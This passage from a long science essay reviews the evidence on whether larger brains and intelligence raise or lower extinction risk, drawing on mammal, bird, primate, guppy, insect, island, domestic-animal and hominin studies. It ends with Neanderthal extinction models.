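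The sample underrepresents rodents and bats and includes no extinct species. Some species are on the Red List partly because their populations are small, which could make the link with population density circular, but removing 21 such species left the results much the same. Brain mass might also simply be a steadier measure of an animal's overall size than body mass, which varies with season and food. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues think this unlikely, because the species span six orders of magnitude in body mass and the models that ignored body mass fitted poorly.

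The biologist Eric Abelson reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a simpler method. *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* reports that species with larger brains for their body size were more likely to be endangered, especially if their bodies were small. Abelson measured more than 1,650 museum specimens from 160 species in the Americas, then examined a second set of more than 600 species from around the world, according to Inquirer's *Big-brained mammals more likely to go extinct* (2016). Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues criticise his analysis for leaving out reproduction, which they consider the real link between brain size and risk.

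Abelson suggested that "endangerment filtering" may explain the weaker pattern in large animals. Many large North American species suffered heavy losses. Some died out and are no longer in the sample, while others are recovering under protection and no longer count as endangered. If this explanation is right, today's list of endangered species partly reflects which species earlier hunting removed.

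### Mammals that died out

In the fossil record, however, carnivores with larger brains relative to their body size were much less likely to go extinct in any given period. The University of Texas at Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores* describes a study in which Abelson compared 224 carnivore species that lived between 40 million and 12,000 years ago. A doubling of brain size was associated with considerably lower odds of extinction for most species, including those the size of a weasel, but made little difference for the largest tenth.

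Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues analysed 105 living carnivores separately from other mammals and still found that larger brains did indirect harm. Differences between orders therefore can't fully explain the conflict with the fossil carnivore study, although the two studies measured different outcomes.

*Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) covers the period between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, when many large mammals disappeared. It uses endocasts to compare the brain sizes of 50 species that died out with those of 291 that are still alive. It leaves out bats and other very small mammals, and also species from small islands, where evolution can change brain size and extinction is more common.

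The survivors had larger brains for their body size, but how much larger depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | How much larger survivors' brains were |
|---|---|
| All species on a single trend line | 83% |
| Allowing for differences between orders | 53% |
| Allowing for the whole family tree | 14% |

The first figure is partly a comparison between different kinds of animal. Many of the extinct species were giant sloths, giant armadillo relatives and giant marsupials, all from groups with small brains. They lived mainly in South America and Australia, where animals had no experience of human hunters when people arrived. Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that small brains may have made this inexperience more dangerous, but inexperience alone could have been enough to wipe them out. The 14 percent figure is the best guide to how a larger brain affected extinction risk among otherwise similar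 animals.

Body size mattered more than brain size. A model using body mass alone had an R² of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect fit. Adding brain size raised this only to 0.84, although the model with both was clearly better by a standard measure that penalises complexity. Only 11 of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals that weighed at least a tonne survived, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*.

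Elephants illustrate the point. Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that large brains helped the living elephants survive while a smaller-brained relative, the American mastodon, died out. But species counts from *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* show that the elephant order as a whole fared worse than several small-brained ones:

| Order | Relative brain size | Species 126,000 years ago | Species today | Share lost |
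|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elephants and relatives | Large | 17 | 2 | 88% |
| Sloths and anteaters | Small | 34 | 10 | 71% |
| Armadillos and relatives | Small | 39 | 20 | 49% |
| Kangaroos, wombats and relatives | Small | 183 | 139 | 24% |
| Carnivores | Large | 277 | 255 | 8% |

Large brains may have improved elephants' chances of avoiding extinction compared with other animals of the same size, but they did not make up for the added risk of having a large body.

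Dembitzer and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the idea that large brains raise extinction risk by slowing reproduction. This conclusion goes too far, because their models didn't include reproduction. Large brains could have slowed population recovery and still been an advantage overall if flexible behaviour saved enough lives.

### Intelligence and branch length in primates

Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues tried to measure persistence more directly. They used existing counts of published reports of five behaviours in 68 living primate species: tool use, innovation, social learning, tactical deception, and getting at hidden or enclosed food. Species that score high on one tend to score high on the others, so the team combined the counts into a single score, *G*, and corrected it for how much each species had been studied. They then used the relationship between *G*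 and brain volume to estimate scores for 68 extinct primates.

Finally, they compared these scores with branch lengths on a dated family tree. A species whose *G* was one standard deviation higher had a branch about 0.35 standard deviations shorter on a logarithmic scale (0.26 to 0.41, depending on how they estimated *G*). They interpret this as evidence that more intelligent species die out sooner.

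But the length of a species' branch can differ from how long the species lasted. The branch runs from the point where the species split from its nearest relative on the tree to its last appearance, or to the present if it is still alive. Suppose two species each last three million years. One never splits, so its branch is three million years long. The other gives rise to a new species after two million years and then lives for another million, so its final branch is only one million years long. A branch can also shorten when palaeontologists discover a close relative and add it to the tree.

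The branch begins at an estimated split date and ends at the last known fossil, which probably predates the extinction because of the Signor–Lipps effect. For living species, the branch ends at the present. Chimpanzees and bonobos have short branches because they separated from each other recently, though both are still alive. The relationship also held when the team excluded living species, which removes this last problem but leaves the split and extinction dates uncertain.

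The same study found that primates with higher *G* split into new species more often, which would produce shorter branches even if intelligence had no effect on extinction. In the best-fitting model that separated the two rates, both splitting and extinction increased with *G*. But a model in which only extinction varied with *G* fit no better than one in which both rates were constant. These models were also fitted only to extinct species, and without survivors for comparison they are weak evidence about which species die out faster.

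If extinction and speciation rates do both rise, intelligence could still persist as a trait, because a group that loses species quickly will keep growing if it produces new ones even faster.

The intelligence estimates are also disputable. For extinct species, they are based only on brain volume, which is an unreliable guide to intelligence even among living primates. The Guinea baboon has a brain of about 155 cubic centimetres and scores 0.74 standard deviations above the average, while the yellow baboon has a slightly larger brain and scores 0.76 below it. The western gorilla, with a brain of 490 cubic centimetres, is roughly average, and the tufted capuchin scores higher with a brain less than a seventh of that size.

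The estimates for the largest-brained human relatives are extrapolated far beyond the range of living non-human primates. They put Neanderthals slightly above modern humans because Neanderthal brains were larger, even though the two species' brains differed in shape. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues acknowledge that brain volume doesn't fully capture *G* and that brain organisation probably also matters.

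They also doubt that slow reproduction fully explains their result. They suggest, though the study didn't test this, that intelligence depends on so many genes that harmful mutations can easily damage it. On this account, intelligence is a net advantage while a species keeps meeting new problems, but becomes a net disadvantage once conditions stabilise and the population shrinks.

### Birds and the cost of raising young

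Birds offer a way to separate the effects of intelligence from those of slow reproduction. In many species the chicks hatch helpless and both parents or other adults feed them, so the mother doesn't have to supply all the energy for growing their brains. Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues note that larger brains don't reduce the number of young in such birds. They think this may be why Nicolakakis, Sol and Lefebvre found no sign in 2003 that large-brained birds are at greater risk of extinction. According to *Behavioral flexibility*, the same 2003 work found that groups of birds with more recorded innovations tend to contain more species.

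In *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds* (2020), Ducatez, Sol and colleagues assembled more than 3,800 field reports of birds eating new foods or feeding in new ways, drawn from 204 ornithology journals. They found that species with more of these innovations had a lower risk of extinction. This supports the cognitive buffer hypothesis more directly than brain size does, because innovation is the behaviour that is supposed to protect the animal. The finding is still a correlation, however. An adaptable diet may protect a species, but a bird that lives in many places also has more opportunities to try new foods and more observers to report it.

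The link between innovation and brain size is uncertain. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) tested 203 birds from 15 species. Species that were better at extracting food from puzzles had larger brains and used more new feeding techniques in the wild, but brain size didn't predict self-control or how well they learned when the rules changed. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* found essentially no correlation between brain size and innovation across 144 species that people had introduced to new regions. Innovation may therefore protect birds even if brain size is a poor measure of it.

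The difference between birds and mammals suggests that a large brain adds most to the risk of extinction when one parent has to raise the young alone. Isler and van Schaik have argued that early humans similarly shared the care of children, and that this raised their "grey ceiling", the brain size above which a species reproduces too slowly to sustain its population.

### Why the results conflict

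Differences in method could explain some of the conflict:

| Evidence | Brain measure | Measure of extinction | Larger brains go with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living mammals, Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues | Relative to body size | Red List status | Higher risk, through slow reproduction |
| Living mammals, *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals* | Relative to body size | Red List status | Higher risk |
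| Late Quaternary mammals, Dembitzer and colleagues | Relative to body size | Actual extinction | Lower risk |
| Fossil carnivores, University of Texas at Austin | Relative to body size | Actual extinction | Lower risk |
| Living and extinct primates, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues | Absolute volume | Branch length | Shorter branches |

The choice between relative and absolute brain size can't explain why the results for living and extinct mammals differ, since all four of those studies adjusted for body size. It may help explain the primate result. Large primates have large brains in absolute terms, and large mammals tend to breed slowly and live at low densities whatever their intelligence. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues chose absolute volume because it predicts *G* better than relative size does, but they didn't correct for body mass, so their result may partly reflect the risks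 of being large.

The difference between Red List status and extinction is a more promising explanation, because it matches the split in the mammal results exactly. Red List status measures how much danger a species seems to be in now, and a species can stay in danger for a long time without dying out. Conservation may also save it. A slow-breeding species could therefore be more likely to become endangered without being more likely to go extinct. Nobody can check this for today's mammals until more of them have recovered or gone extinct.

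Abelson prefers another explanation, that humans have changed what kills animals. Live Science's *Big-Brained Mammals at Greatest Risk of Extinction* reports that he told Discovery News the pattern in living mammals is the reverse of the one in 40 million years of carnivore fossils. He thinks even a clever animal can't use its intelligence to overcome a badly polluted or degraded habitat.

Human pressure has been strong enough to matter. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* estimated when each of 351 mammal species died out over the last 126,000 years and tested what predicted the extinction rate. A model using only human population size predicted it with 96 percent accuracy. A model using global temperature was 64 percent accurate, hardly better than the 59 percent from a model with a constant extinction rate. The current rate is about 1,700 times the rate at the start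 of the period.

The 96 percent figure measures how closely the model's running total of losses follows the record, not the share of extinctions that humans caused. Human numbers and extinctions both rose over the period, so some agreement would be likely even if humans hadn't caused the losses. However, in the same analysis, extinctions also increased around the time people reached Australia and the Americas. The model doesn't predict which species died, so it can't show whether large brains helped species survive.

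Abelson's explanation has a problem if humans drove the Late Quaternary extinctions, because larger-brained species were then more likely to survive human pressure in the past but are more likely to be endangered under it today. Human pressure may also have begun even earlier. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* found that large carnivores there died out faster as the brains of early human relatives grew, although forests were shrinking at the same time and the study couldn't separate the two causes. Some of Abelson's fossil carnivores may therefore have lived under human influence.

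A more precise version of his explanation is that the effect of a large brain depends on how many deaths an animal can learn to avoid. Suppose that a new threat would kill members of a population at a rate *m* per year, and that flexible behaviour prevents a share *b* of those deaths. The population can hold its numbers as long as its maximum growth rate *r* is at least *m*(1 − *b*), so the most severe threat it can withstand is

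*m* = *r*/(1 − *b*)

A hypothetical small-brained species that can grow at 0.20 per year and avoids none of the deaths a threat would cause can withstand a threat of up to 0.20. A large-brained species that grows at only 0.12 but avoids half the deaths can withstand 0.24, so it is safer. If the threat changes and the large-brained species can avoid only a fifth of the deaths, its limit falls to 0.15 and it becomes the more vulnerable. With these growth rates, the large brain is an advantage only if it prevents more than 40 percent of the deaths.

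This could reconcile the studies. An animal might learn to keep away from people with spears, but have much less chance against guns or the loss of its forest. It would also explain why birds that innovate seem safer, since they get the benefit with a smaller loss of reproduction. But no study has measured *b* for a range of species, and the evidence on habitat loss is especially limited.

Earlier extinctions may also have contributed. If small-brained large mammals died out disproportionately in the Late Quaternary, studies of living mammals omit many of the species that would have made large brains look protective.

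None of this justifies expecting a mammal species to last for a longer or shorter time simply because it has a large brain. Any adjustment would have to be based on the particular threat, how many deaths from it the animals can avoid, and how quickly they can breed to replace those that still die.

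## What intelligence costs, and when evolution gives it up

A population can survive a change in its surroundings and still lose its ancestors' intelligence, because natural selection preserves a capacity only while it adds more offspring than it takes away. Suppose a gene variant improves learning. Building and running the extra nerve tissue reduces the number of surviving offspring the variant's bearers have by a fraction C, whether or not they ever need to learn anything. Learning proves useful to a share *p* of the bearers and increases their surviving offspring by a fraction B. Roughly, the variant spreads if *p*B is greater than C and declines if it is smaller.

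If a variant that improves learning raises fitness by 10 percent in the animals that use it (B) and lowers fitness by 2 percent in every bearer (C), it spreads as long as more than a fifth of its bearers use it. If the main predator disappears and that share falls to a tenth, the variant declines. Evolution can therefore remove intelligence that still helps some animals.

Comparisons between species rarely isolate C, because species differ in many other ways. Since about 2000, biologists have measured C by breeding animals for larger brains or better learning and recording what else changes.

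### Guppies bred for larger and smaller brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy Reveals Costs*, started with three groups of 75 pairs of guppies descended from wild Trinidadian fish. They could weigh the brains only after the fish died, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before killing and dissecting the parents. In each group they bred one line from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body length, and another from the offspring of the 15 pairs with the smallest. After two generations, brain size differed by 9 percent between the large-brained and small-brained lines, while body size stayed the same.

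The team then trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols. When the researchers took the food away, large-brained females were more likely to swim to the correct card. But large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about a fifth in males and somewhat less in females, and large-brained females had about a fifth fewer young in their first brood.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the test measured learning. Small-brained fish might have eaten less during training, for example, or large-brained fish might have preferred four symbols from the start. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, replied that the fish had no other food, so all must have eaten, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no such preference. This answers both objections, but it is harder to rule out that large-brained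 fish noticed the symbols more easily.

Later tests gave mixed results. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) reported in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning* that large-brained males were faster to learn a route through a maze to a female. But *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* (2020) tested 96 females on a task in which the rewarded choice keeps switching, and found that brain size didn't predict how they approached it. By then the lines differed by about 15 percent in brain size and 12 percent in number of neurons.

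In *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*, Kotrschal, Buechel and colleagues (2015) tested whether larger brains help fish survive. They built six artificial streams and put 800 guppies in each, half large-brained and half small-brained. After six weeks they added a pike cichlid, which hunts guppies in the wild, and counted the survivors every week until week 20.

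| Group | Survived to week 20 |
|---|---|
| Large-brained females | 50.2% |
| Small-brained females | 43.6% |
| Large-brained males | 38.3% |
| Small-brained males | 40.0% |

The difference between the two groups of males was too small to distinguish from chance. Large-brained males are more colourful, which may have made them easier for the cichlids to see and cancelled any advantage. The benefit to females may also depend on their size. *Predation impacts brain allometry in female guppies (Poecilia reticulata)* (2022) describes a later experiment in which large females that survived predators had larger brains for their body size than fish kept without predators, but small survivors had smaller ones.

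In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) kept guppies from the same lines in separate tanks, with plenty of food and no predators. Large-brained fish lived 1,044 days on average, 18 percent less than the 1,274 days for small-brained fish. The cause is unknown, although large-brained fish also have a weaker innate immune response.

These results are compatible, because the fish in the streams were less than a year old when the experiment ended and about half had already died. Few guppies that live among predators would reach the age at which a large brain shortens life. The loss of offspring matters more, since it starts with the first brood. If we combine the females' 15 percent relative gain in survival with the loss of a fifth of their young, large-brained females have about 8 percent fewer offspring overall. This estimate is crude, because it combines broods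 from safe tanks with survival in one kind of stream, but it shows that a larger brain can improve survival and still reduce the total number of offspring.

The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that large brains evolve in exchange for smaller guts, was wary of applying the guppy results to other animals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, she called for similar work on mammals such as mice, since different species may make different trade-offs to evolve large brains.

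### Insects bred for learning

Experiments on fruit flies avoid the question of what brain size measures, because researchers can breed directly for learning. *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) describes 51 generations of such breeding. The researchers offered flies two fruit-flavoured foods, one of them made bitter. Later they offered both without the bitter taste, and bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the food that hadn't been bitter. Flies that remembered which food had been bitter left more descendants, and over the generations the flies became better at learning.

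*A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery and Kawecki, 2003) reports that larvae from the better-learning lines did worse than ordinary larvae when competing for scarce food. The larvae had no use for the adults' skill at choosing where to lay eggs, which suggests that the ability to learn puts flies at a disadvantage even when they don't use it.

Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that adult flies from lines bred for learning lived 15 percent shorter lives on average and laid slightly fewer eggs late in life. These flies developed at the normal rate and tolerated drying out as well as other flies. Flies bred for long life learned worse than ordinary flies, but only when young.

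Two other experiments reduced learning ability without breeding for poor learners. In one, Kolss and Kawecki raised flies on poor food for many generations. According to *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites*, the flies survived better on it and developed faster, but they learned less well.

Hollis and Kawecki (2014), in *Male cognitive performance declines in the absence of sexual selection*, instead removed one of the benefits of learning. They compared flies whose ancestors had competed for mates with flies whose ancestors had each been assigned a single mate. Males from the monogamous lines were worse at learning to avoid a smell paired with violent shaking. They also wasted more time courting unreceptive females when put in a vial with five of them and one receptive female. The New York Times (2014) reported that the decline took a few dozen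 generations. A similar experiment on seed beetles gave weaker support, because after 35 generations males from the competitive lines were better at finding mates but didn't learn faster.

Not every experiment finds a clear cost. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, bred parasitic wasps for ten generations to associate a colour with food. The better learners had as much body fat and as many eggs and offspring as ordinary wasps. Their risk of death at any given age was 22 percent higher, but the 95 percent interval ran from 12 percent lower to 69 percent higher, so the experiment could easily have missed a cost as large as the one in flies.

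The researchers then stopped selecting some of the lines for 22 generations while continuing to select others every six or seven generations. On a scale where zero means no learned preference, the occasionally selected lines scored 25 points higher than ordinary wasps, and the unselected lines about 17 points higher. If the occasionally selected lines had kept their ability, the unselected lines had lost about a third of their gain. This suggests that learning well has a small disadvantage that the other measurements missed.

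However, *Genetic association of intelligence with longevity in Drosophila melanogaster* (Khan, Lkhagva and colleagues, 2025) reports that intelligence and long life go together in flies, and that a more stable genome contributes to both. This needn't contradict the breeding experiments. Flies that accumulate less genetic damage may learn better and live longer, but selecting harder for learning could still take resources away from everything else. *Nematode mind* (2025), a review of learning in worms, points out that two traits can also work against each other for reasons other than a limited supply of energy.

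*The quick are the dead* found that pheasants survived longer in the wild if they were slow to reverse a learned association. But a shorter life is not always an evolutionary loss. The paper also describes an experiment in which male worms bred to learn smells were less likely to survive but sired more offspring, so selection could still have favoured them.

### What laboratory generations can show

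The best of these experiments compare several separately bred lines with controls from the same stock. If most of the lines show the same disadvantage, it probably comes from the genes that selection favoured, or from others inherited with them, rather than from chance. Comparisons between wild species can't establish this genetic link.

But a few dozen generations can reveal only fairly large effects. In the simplest model, if animals with a variant have 1 percent fewer offspring, the ratio of animals with the variant to animals without it falls by 1 percent each generation. If half the population has the variant at the start, about 40 percent have it after 40 generations. Going from 99 percent of the population to 1 percent would take about 900 generations, or about 90 if the animals had 10 percent fewer offspring. In nature, a disadvantage too small for any laboratory to detect could remove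 an ability within a few tens of thousands of years.

Laboratory experiments may also overstate the drawbacks of intelligence. Selection over such a short period mostly reshuffles variants that already exist, and the first ones to spread may have harmful side effects that later mutations would reduce. A wild lineage has millions of years to reduce the drawbacks of a large brain. Laboratory life also removes most of the problems that intelligence might solve, but it may still favour rapid breeding. The experiments measured how long individuals lived, and none ran long enough to show whether a population of better learners would last longer than an ordinary one.

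### Island goats and bats

*Myotragus* was a small relative of sheep and goats that lived on Mallorca and Menorca. Its ancestors reached the islands between 5.6 and 5.3 million years ago, when the Mediterranean had partly dried up, and the lineage died out only after people arrived, about 4,500 years ago. In 2004 the palaeontologists Meike Köhler and Salvador Moyà-Solà estimated that its brain was about half the size expected for a hoofed mammal of its weight, and found that its eyes had shrunk too. They explained that food was scarce and, with no predators to watch for, the animal could save energy by having a smaller brain and eyes.

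The estimated reduction in *Myotragus*'s relative brain size depends on its body weight, which is hard to estimate because its legs were unusually short and thick. The cause is also uncertain, because island life doesn't always have this effect. *Virtual endocast of the late Miocene Hoplitomeryx matthei* (2025) found only a minor reduction in a hoofed mammal from what was then an island in southern Italy. Unlike *Hoplitomeryx*, *Myotragus* had also lost part of the rear of its neocortex, which processes vision, and had smaller olfactory bulbs. It may therefore have lost much of its sight and smell but less of its ability to solve problems.

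Whatever it lost, its lineage lasted more than 5 million years, longer than most published averages for mammal species, and had a reduced brain for at least part of that time. This is probably the best natural evidence that a lineage can give up brain tissue and persist. It also shows the danger, because a small brain was no longer sufficient once humans landed.

Bats are a less certain case. In 2005 Kamran Safi and colleagues estimated ancestral brain size from living species and inferred that brains had shrunk in lineages that fly fast in open air, and grown in those that manoeuvre among vegetation. They proposed that a fast flier has to carry the weight of its brain but has fewer obstacles to avoid. However, in 2012 Lu Yao and colleagues scanned fossil skulls and found that early bats had relatively small brains, which suggests that fast fliers may have gained less brain tissue than other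 bats without losing any. Even if their brains did shrink, the difference may lie in the parts that process echoes and control flight, so the shrinkage would be weak evidence of a loss of general intelligence.

### Domesticated animals

Most domesticated mammals have smaller brains for their size than their wild relatives. Estimates put the reduction at about a third in pigs and a quarter in cattle. The usual explanation is that humans feed and protect these animals, so they no longer need to find food or detect danger. Another is that farmers bred the calmest animals, and the parts of the brain involved in fear shrank as a result. A 2021 study by Ana Balcarcel and colleagues supports the second explanation, finding that cattle breeds that people handle closely have smaller brains than fighting bulls, which breeders select for aggression.

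Selection for tameness doesn't always reduce the brain, though. In a long-running Russian experiment, breeders selected farm foxes for friendliness to humans, and scans published in 2021 showed that these foxes had more grey matter than ordinary farm foxes. Some published estimates of brain reduction may also be too high. Researchers often have to compare domestic animals with living wild animals instead of their true ancestors, and breeding for meat lowers relative brain size by increasing body mass without enlarging the brain.

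A smaller brain does not make an animal worse at everything. Dogs follow a pointing human finger better than wolves do, although wolves tend to persist longer with a difficult puzzle. Domestication has probably changed which problems an animal is good at, and tests designed around the life of a wild animal will make this change look like a decline.

The change may also be reversible. In 2023 Ann-Kathrin Pohle and colleagues compared wild American mink, farmed mink and feral mink descended from farm escapees in Poland. The feral mink had regained almost all of the lost brain size within about 50 generations. Feral pigs and some other animals don't seem to have regained theirs, so recovery may depend on how much of the original genetic variation survives.

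### *Homo floresiensis*

The most striking possible loss is in our own genus. *Homo floresiensis* lived on the Indonesian island of Flores, stood a little over a metre tall, and disappeared about 50,000 years ago. The one well-preserved skull held a brain of about 426 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a chimpanzee's and less than a third the size of ours.

Many researchers think that *Homo floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus*, a much larger human species that had reached Java more than a million years earlier, and that it shrank because the island had little food. But its brain seems too small even for its body. If its ancestor had a brain of 860 cubic centimetres, a reasonable figure for early *Homo erectus* on Java, and the lineage's body mass then halved, the two-thirds rule predicts a brain of about 540. The actual brain was about 20 percent smaller than that. However, brain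 size varies much less with body size among adults of one species than between species. If we use the quarter power instead, the expected brain is about 720 and the shortfall is about 40 percent.

In 2009, Eleanor Weston and Adrian Lister reported that the extinct dwarf hippos of Madagascar had brains up to 30 percent smaller than that of a mainland hippo scaled down to the same body size. Island life can therefore shrink a brain by more than body size predicts, perhaps by enough to explain the small brain of *Homo floresiensis*. It can also have the opposite effect, as in the dwarf elephant of Sicily, which had a very high EQ.

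Some researchers argue from the shape of its wrists, feet and jaw that *Homo floresiensis* descended from an earlier and smaller human, closer to *Homo habilis*, whose brain was about 600 cubic centimetres. If they are right, the brain of *Homo floresiensis* shrank only moderately. The skull is very unlikely to have belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder, as others once argued, because equally small teeth and jaw fragments from another site on Flores are about 700,000 years old. These fossils also show that small-bodied humans lived on the island for more than half a million years, but no complete skull of that age is known, so it is unclear when the brain became small.

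It is even less clear that *Homo floresiensis* was less able than its ancestors. It made stone tools and probably used them to butcher young *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants. The tools are simple, but so are many that larger-brained humans made. In 2005, Dean Falk and colleagues reported from an endocast, a model of the inside of the braincase, that parts of the frontal lobes were unusually developed for so small a brain. But an endocast shows only surface detail, which is weak evidence about thought. The tools are better evidence. They rule out a decline to chimpanzee-level abilities, but they don't show whether the species' language, planning or social life had become simpler.

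### Whether human brains have shrunk recently

Anthropologists have argued for decades that human brains are smaller than they were in the last ice age. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues used a statistical method to find when the trend in brain size changed, based on measurements of almost 1,000 skulls of humans and their relatives from the last 10 million years. They found that the increase in brain size sped up about 2.1 million and 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago.

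They suggested that people in large societies could rely on knowledge held by others, and later on writing, so each person needed less brain tissue. They compared humans with ants, some of which divide tasks among specialised workers and have evolved smaller brains. If they are right, individuals lost some of their capacity because they could rely on the group instead.

Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the same data in 2022 and found no decline. More than half of the skulls came from the last century or so, which left few from the period when the change supposedly happened. When they limited the analysis to our own species, they found that brain size had been stable for as long as 300,000 years. They also questioned the proposed cause, because complex societies arose thousands of years apart in different regions and some populations never formed them, so the hypothesis does not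 predict a single worldwide date for the decline.

DeSilva and colleagues answered in 2023 with more skulls from recent millennia. They maintained that brains had shrunk, but treated the timing and cause as open questions. The same year, Jeff Stibel analysed 298 skulls from the last 50,000 years and found that brains were roughly 10 percent smaller in the warm period since the last ice age than before it. He attributed this to climate, because smaller bodies and brains lose heat more easily. So there is some independent support for a decline since the ice age, but very little for dating it to 3,000 years ago.

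Even a real decline in brain size might not be genetic. In 2024 Charles DeCarli and colleagues reported on brain scans of people from Framingham, Massachusetts. Those born in the 1970s had nearly 7 percent more space inside their skulls than those born in the 1930s. Genes can't change that much in forty years, so better childhood health and nutrition are the likely causes. Early farmers often ate poorly and suffered more disease than the hunters before them, which could have made their brains smaller by a similar amount without genetic change.

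The effect on ability would probably be small in any case. Among people today, brain volume and intelligence test scores correlate at about 0.24, according to a 2022 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues. A 10 percent loss is roughly one standard deviation in brain volume. If the whole correlation were causal, this would lower the average score by about a quarter of a standard deviation, or 3 to 4 IQ points. Average scores in many countries rose by more than that during the twentieth century.

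## What happened to the other human species

*Homo sapiens* is the only survivor of several human species that made tools and had large brains. The extinct ones are the closest comparison we have for judging how long species with minds like ours last. Most left few fossils, and the dates of nearly all of them are disputed.

The table lists published ages alongside estimates from van Holstein and Foley's *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins* (2024), which modelled how long each species probably existed before its first known fossil and after its last.

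| Species | First known (years ago) | Last known (years ago) | Modelled range (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo habilis* | 2.35 million | 1.65 million | 2.54–1.23 million |
| *Homo rudolfensis* | About 2.1 million | About 1.8 million | 2.26–1.51 million |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.8–2 million | About 110,000 | 2.11 million to under 10,000 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 700,000–875,000 | 100,000 to over 200,000 | 1.32 million to 80,000 |
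| Neanderthals | 430,000 | 40,000 | 840,000 to 10,000 |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000 | 240,000 | – |
| Denisovans | 200,000 | 50,000–30,000 | – |
| *Homo luzonensis* | At least 67,000 | About 50,000 | – |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 700,000 | 50,000 | 1.14 million to 40,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | Still alive | 330,000 to the present |

The modelled dates roughly double the average lifespan of the extinct species. Some correction is reasonable, but this one clearly makes the extinctions too recent. It puts the Neanderthals' extinction at about 10,000 years ago, although archaeologists have excavated many European sites from the preceding 30,000 years without finding any Neanderthals.

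The number of species is uncertain, as are the dates. *Past Extinctions of Homo Species Coincided with Increased Vulnerability to Climatic Change* (Raia, Mondanaro and colleagues, 2020) covers six species and leaves out five other groups because their fossils come from too few places and periods. It merges *H. rudolfensis* into *H. habilis*, and some researchers would merge all the early forms. It also treats *H. habilis* and the early African form of *H. erectus* as species that probably evolved into later ones. On that view, only three of the six truly died out. New evidence can also merge species, as in 2025, when ancient proteins and DNA showed that a skull from Harbin in China, which had been named as a separate species, *Homo longi*, belonged to a Denisovan. Some anthropologists count Neanderthals as a branch of our own species because they had children with *H. sapiens*.

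These choices moderately affect the base rate. If the hazard is constant, the best estimate of it is the number of extinctions divided by the total time that all the species, including the survivor, have existed. The published dates that van Holstein and Foley collected for *H. sapiens* and five extinct species give five extinctions in 3.4 million species-years, or about 1.5 per million species-years. Their modelled dates for the same species give about 0.7. Both rates are within the range of published estimates for other mammals, so there is no sign in these figures that being human made a species last unusually long.

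*Laws of macroevolutionary expansion* reports that human species and their close relatives, unlike most mammals, seem to have become more likely to die out the longer they existed. But the pattern is weaker with a more conservative list of species, so it may partly come from specialists dividing the fossils into too many species.

### Competition with *Homo sapiens*

Neanderthals are the only extinct humans whose disappearance researchers can study in detail. They lived in Europe and western Asia for about 390,000 years and died out around 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after *H. sapiens* spread into Europe. The climate was also swinging rapidly between cold and mild at the time, in swings called Dansgaard–Oeschger events.

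The climate physicist Axel Timmermann tried to separate these causes in *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020). His computer model moves Neanderthals and *H. sapiens* across a map of Eurasia as temperature, rainfall and vegetation change. The two populations eat the same food, and a small fraction interbreed. He could switch each process on or off and compare the result with the archaeological and genetic record, according to the IBS Center for Climate Physics, which he directs. The simulated Neanderthals died out at a realistic pace only if *H. sapiens* was considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate change mattered in some regions, especially northern Europe, but was not a major cause overall.

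A much simpler model shows why the advantage has to be large. Suppose that the land could support *K* Neanderthals, that *S* members of *H. sapiens* already live there and eat the same food, and that *r* is the Neanderthals' maximum growth rate. The number of Neanderthals, *N*, then changes at the rate

d*N*/d*t* = *rN*(1 − (*N* + *S*)/*K*)

If *H. sapiens* can extract 5 percent more from the same land, *S* settles at 1.05*K*. The last Neanderthals then decline by 5 percent of *r* each year. With *r* at 0.8 percent, a plausible figure for hunter-gatherers, a population of 10,000 takes about 23,000 years to fall to one individual. With a 50 percent advantage it takes about 2,300 years, and only this larger advantage fits an overlap of a few thousand years.

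Timmermann's model doesn't explain the source of *H. sapiens*' advantage. The IBS Center suggests better hunting, more resistance to disease or higher fertility. Timmermann inferred the advantage from the Neanderthals' disappearance, so the result isn't independent evidence that *H. sapiens* was more capable. His conclusions also varied. *Simulating Neanderthal extinction* (Timmermann, 2020), a conference summary of the work, found no discernible role for climate and named interbreeding as one of the main causes, while the IBS Center's account of the published paper rules interbreeding out.

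His best argument against climate as the cause of their extinction is that Neanderthals had already survived more dramatic climate shifts than those at the time they disappeared. This argument doesn't depend on the model.

### Small numbers and bad luck

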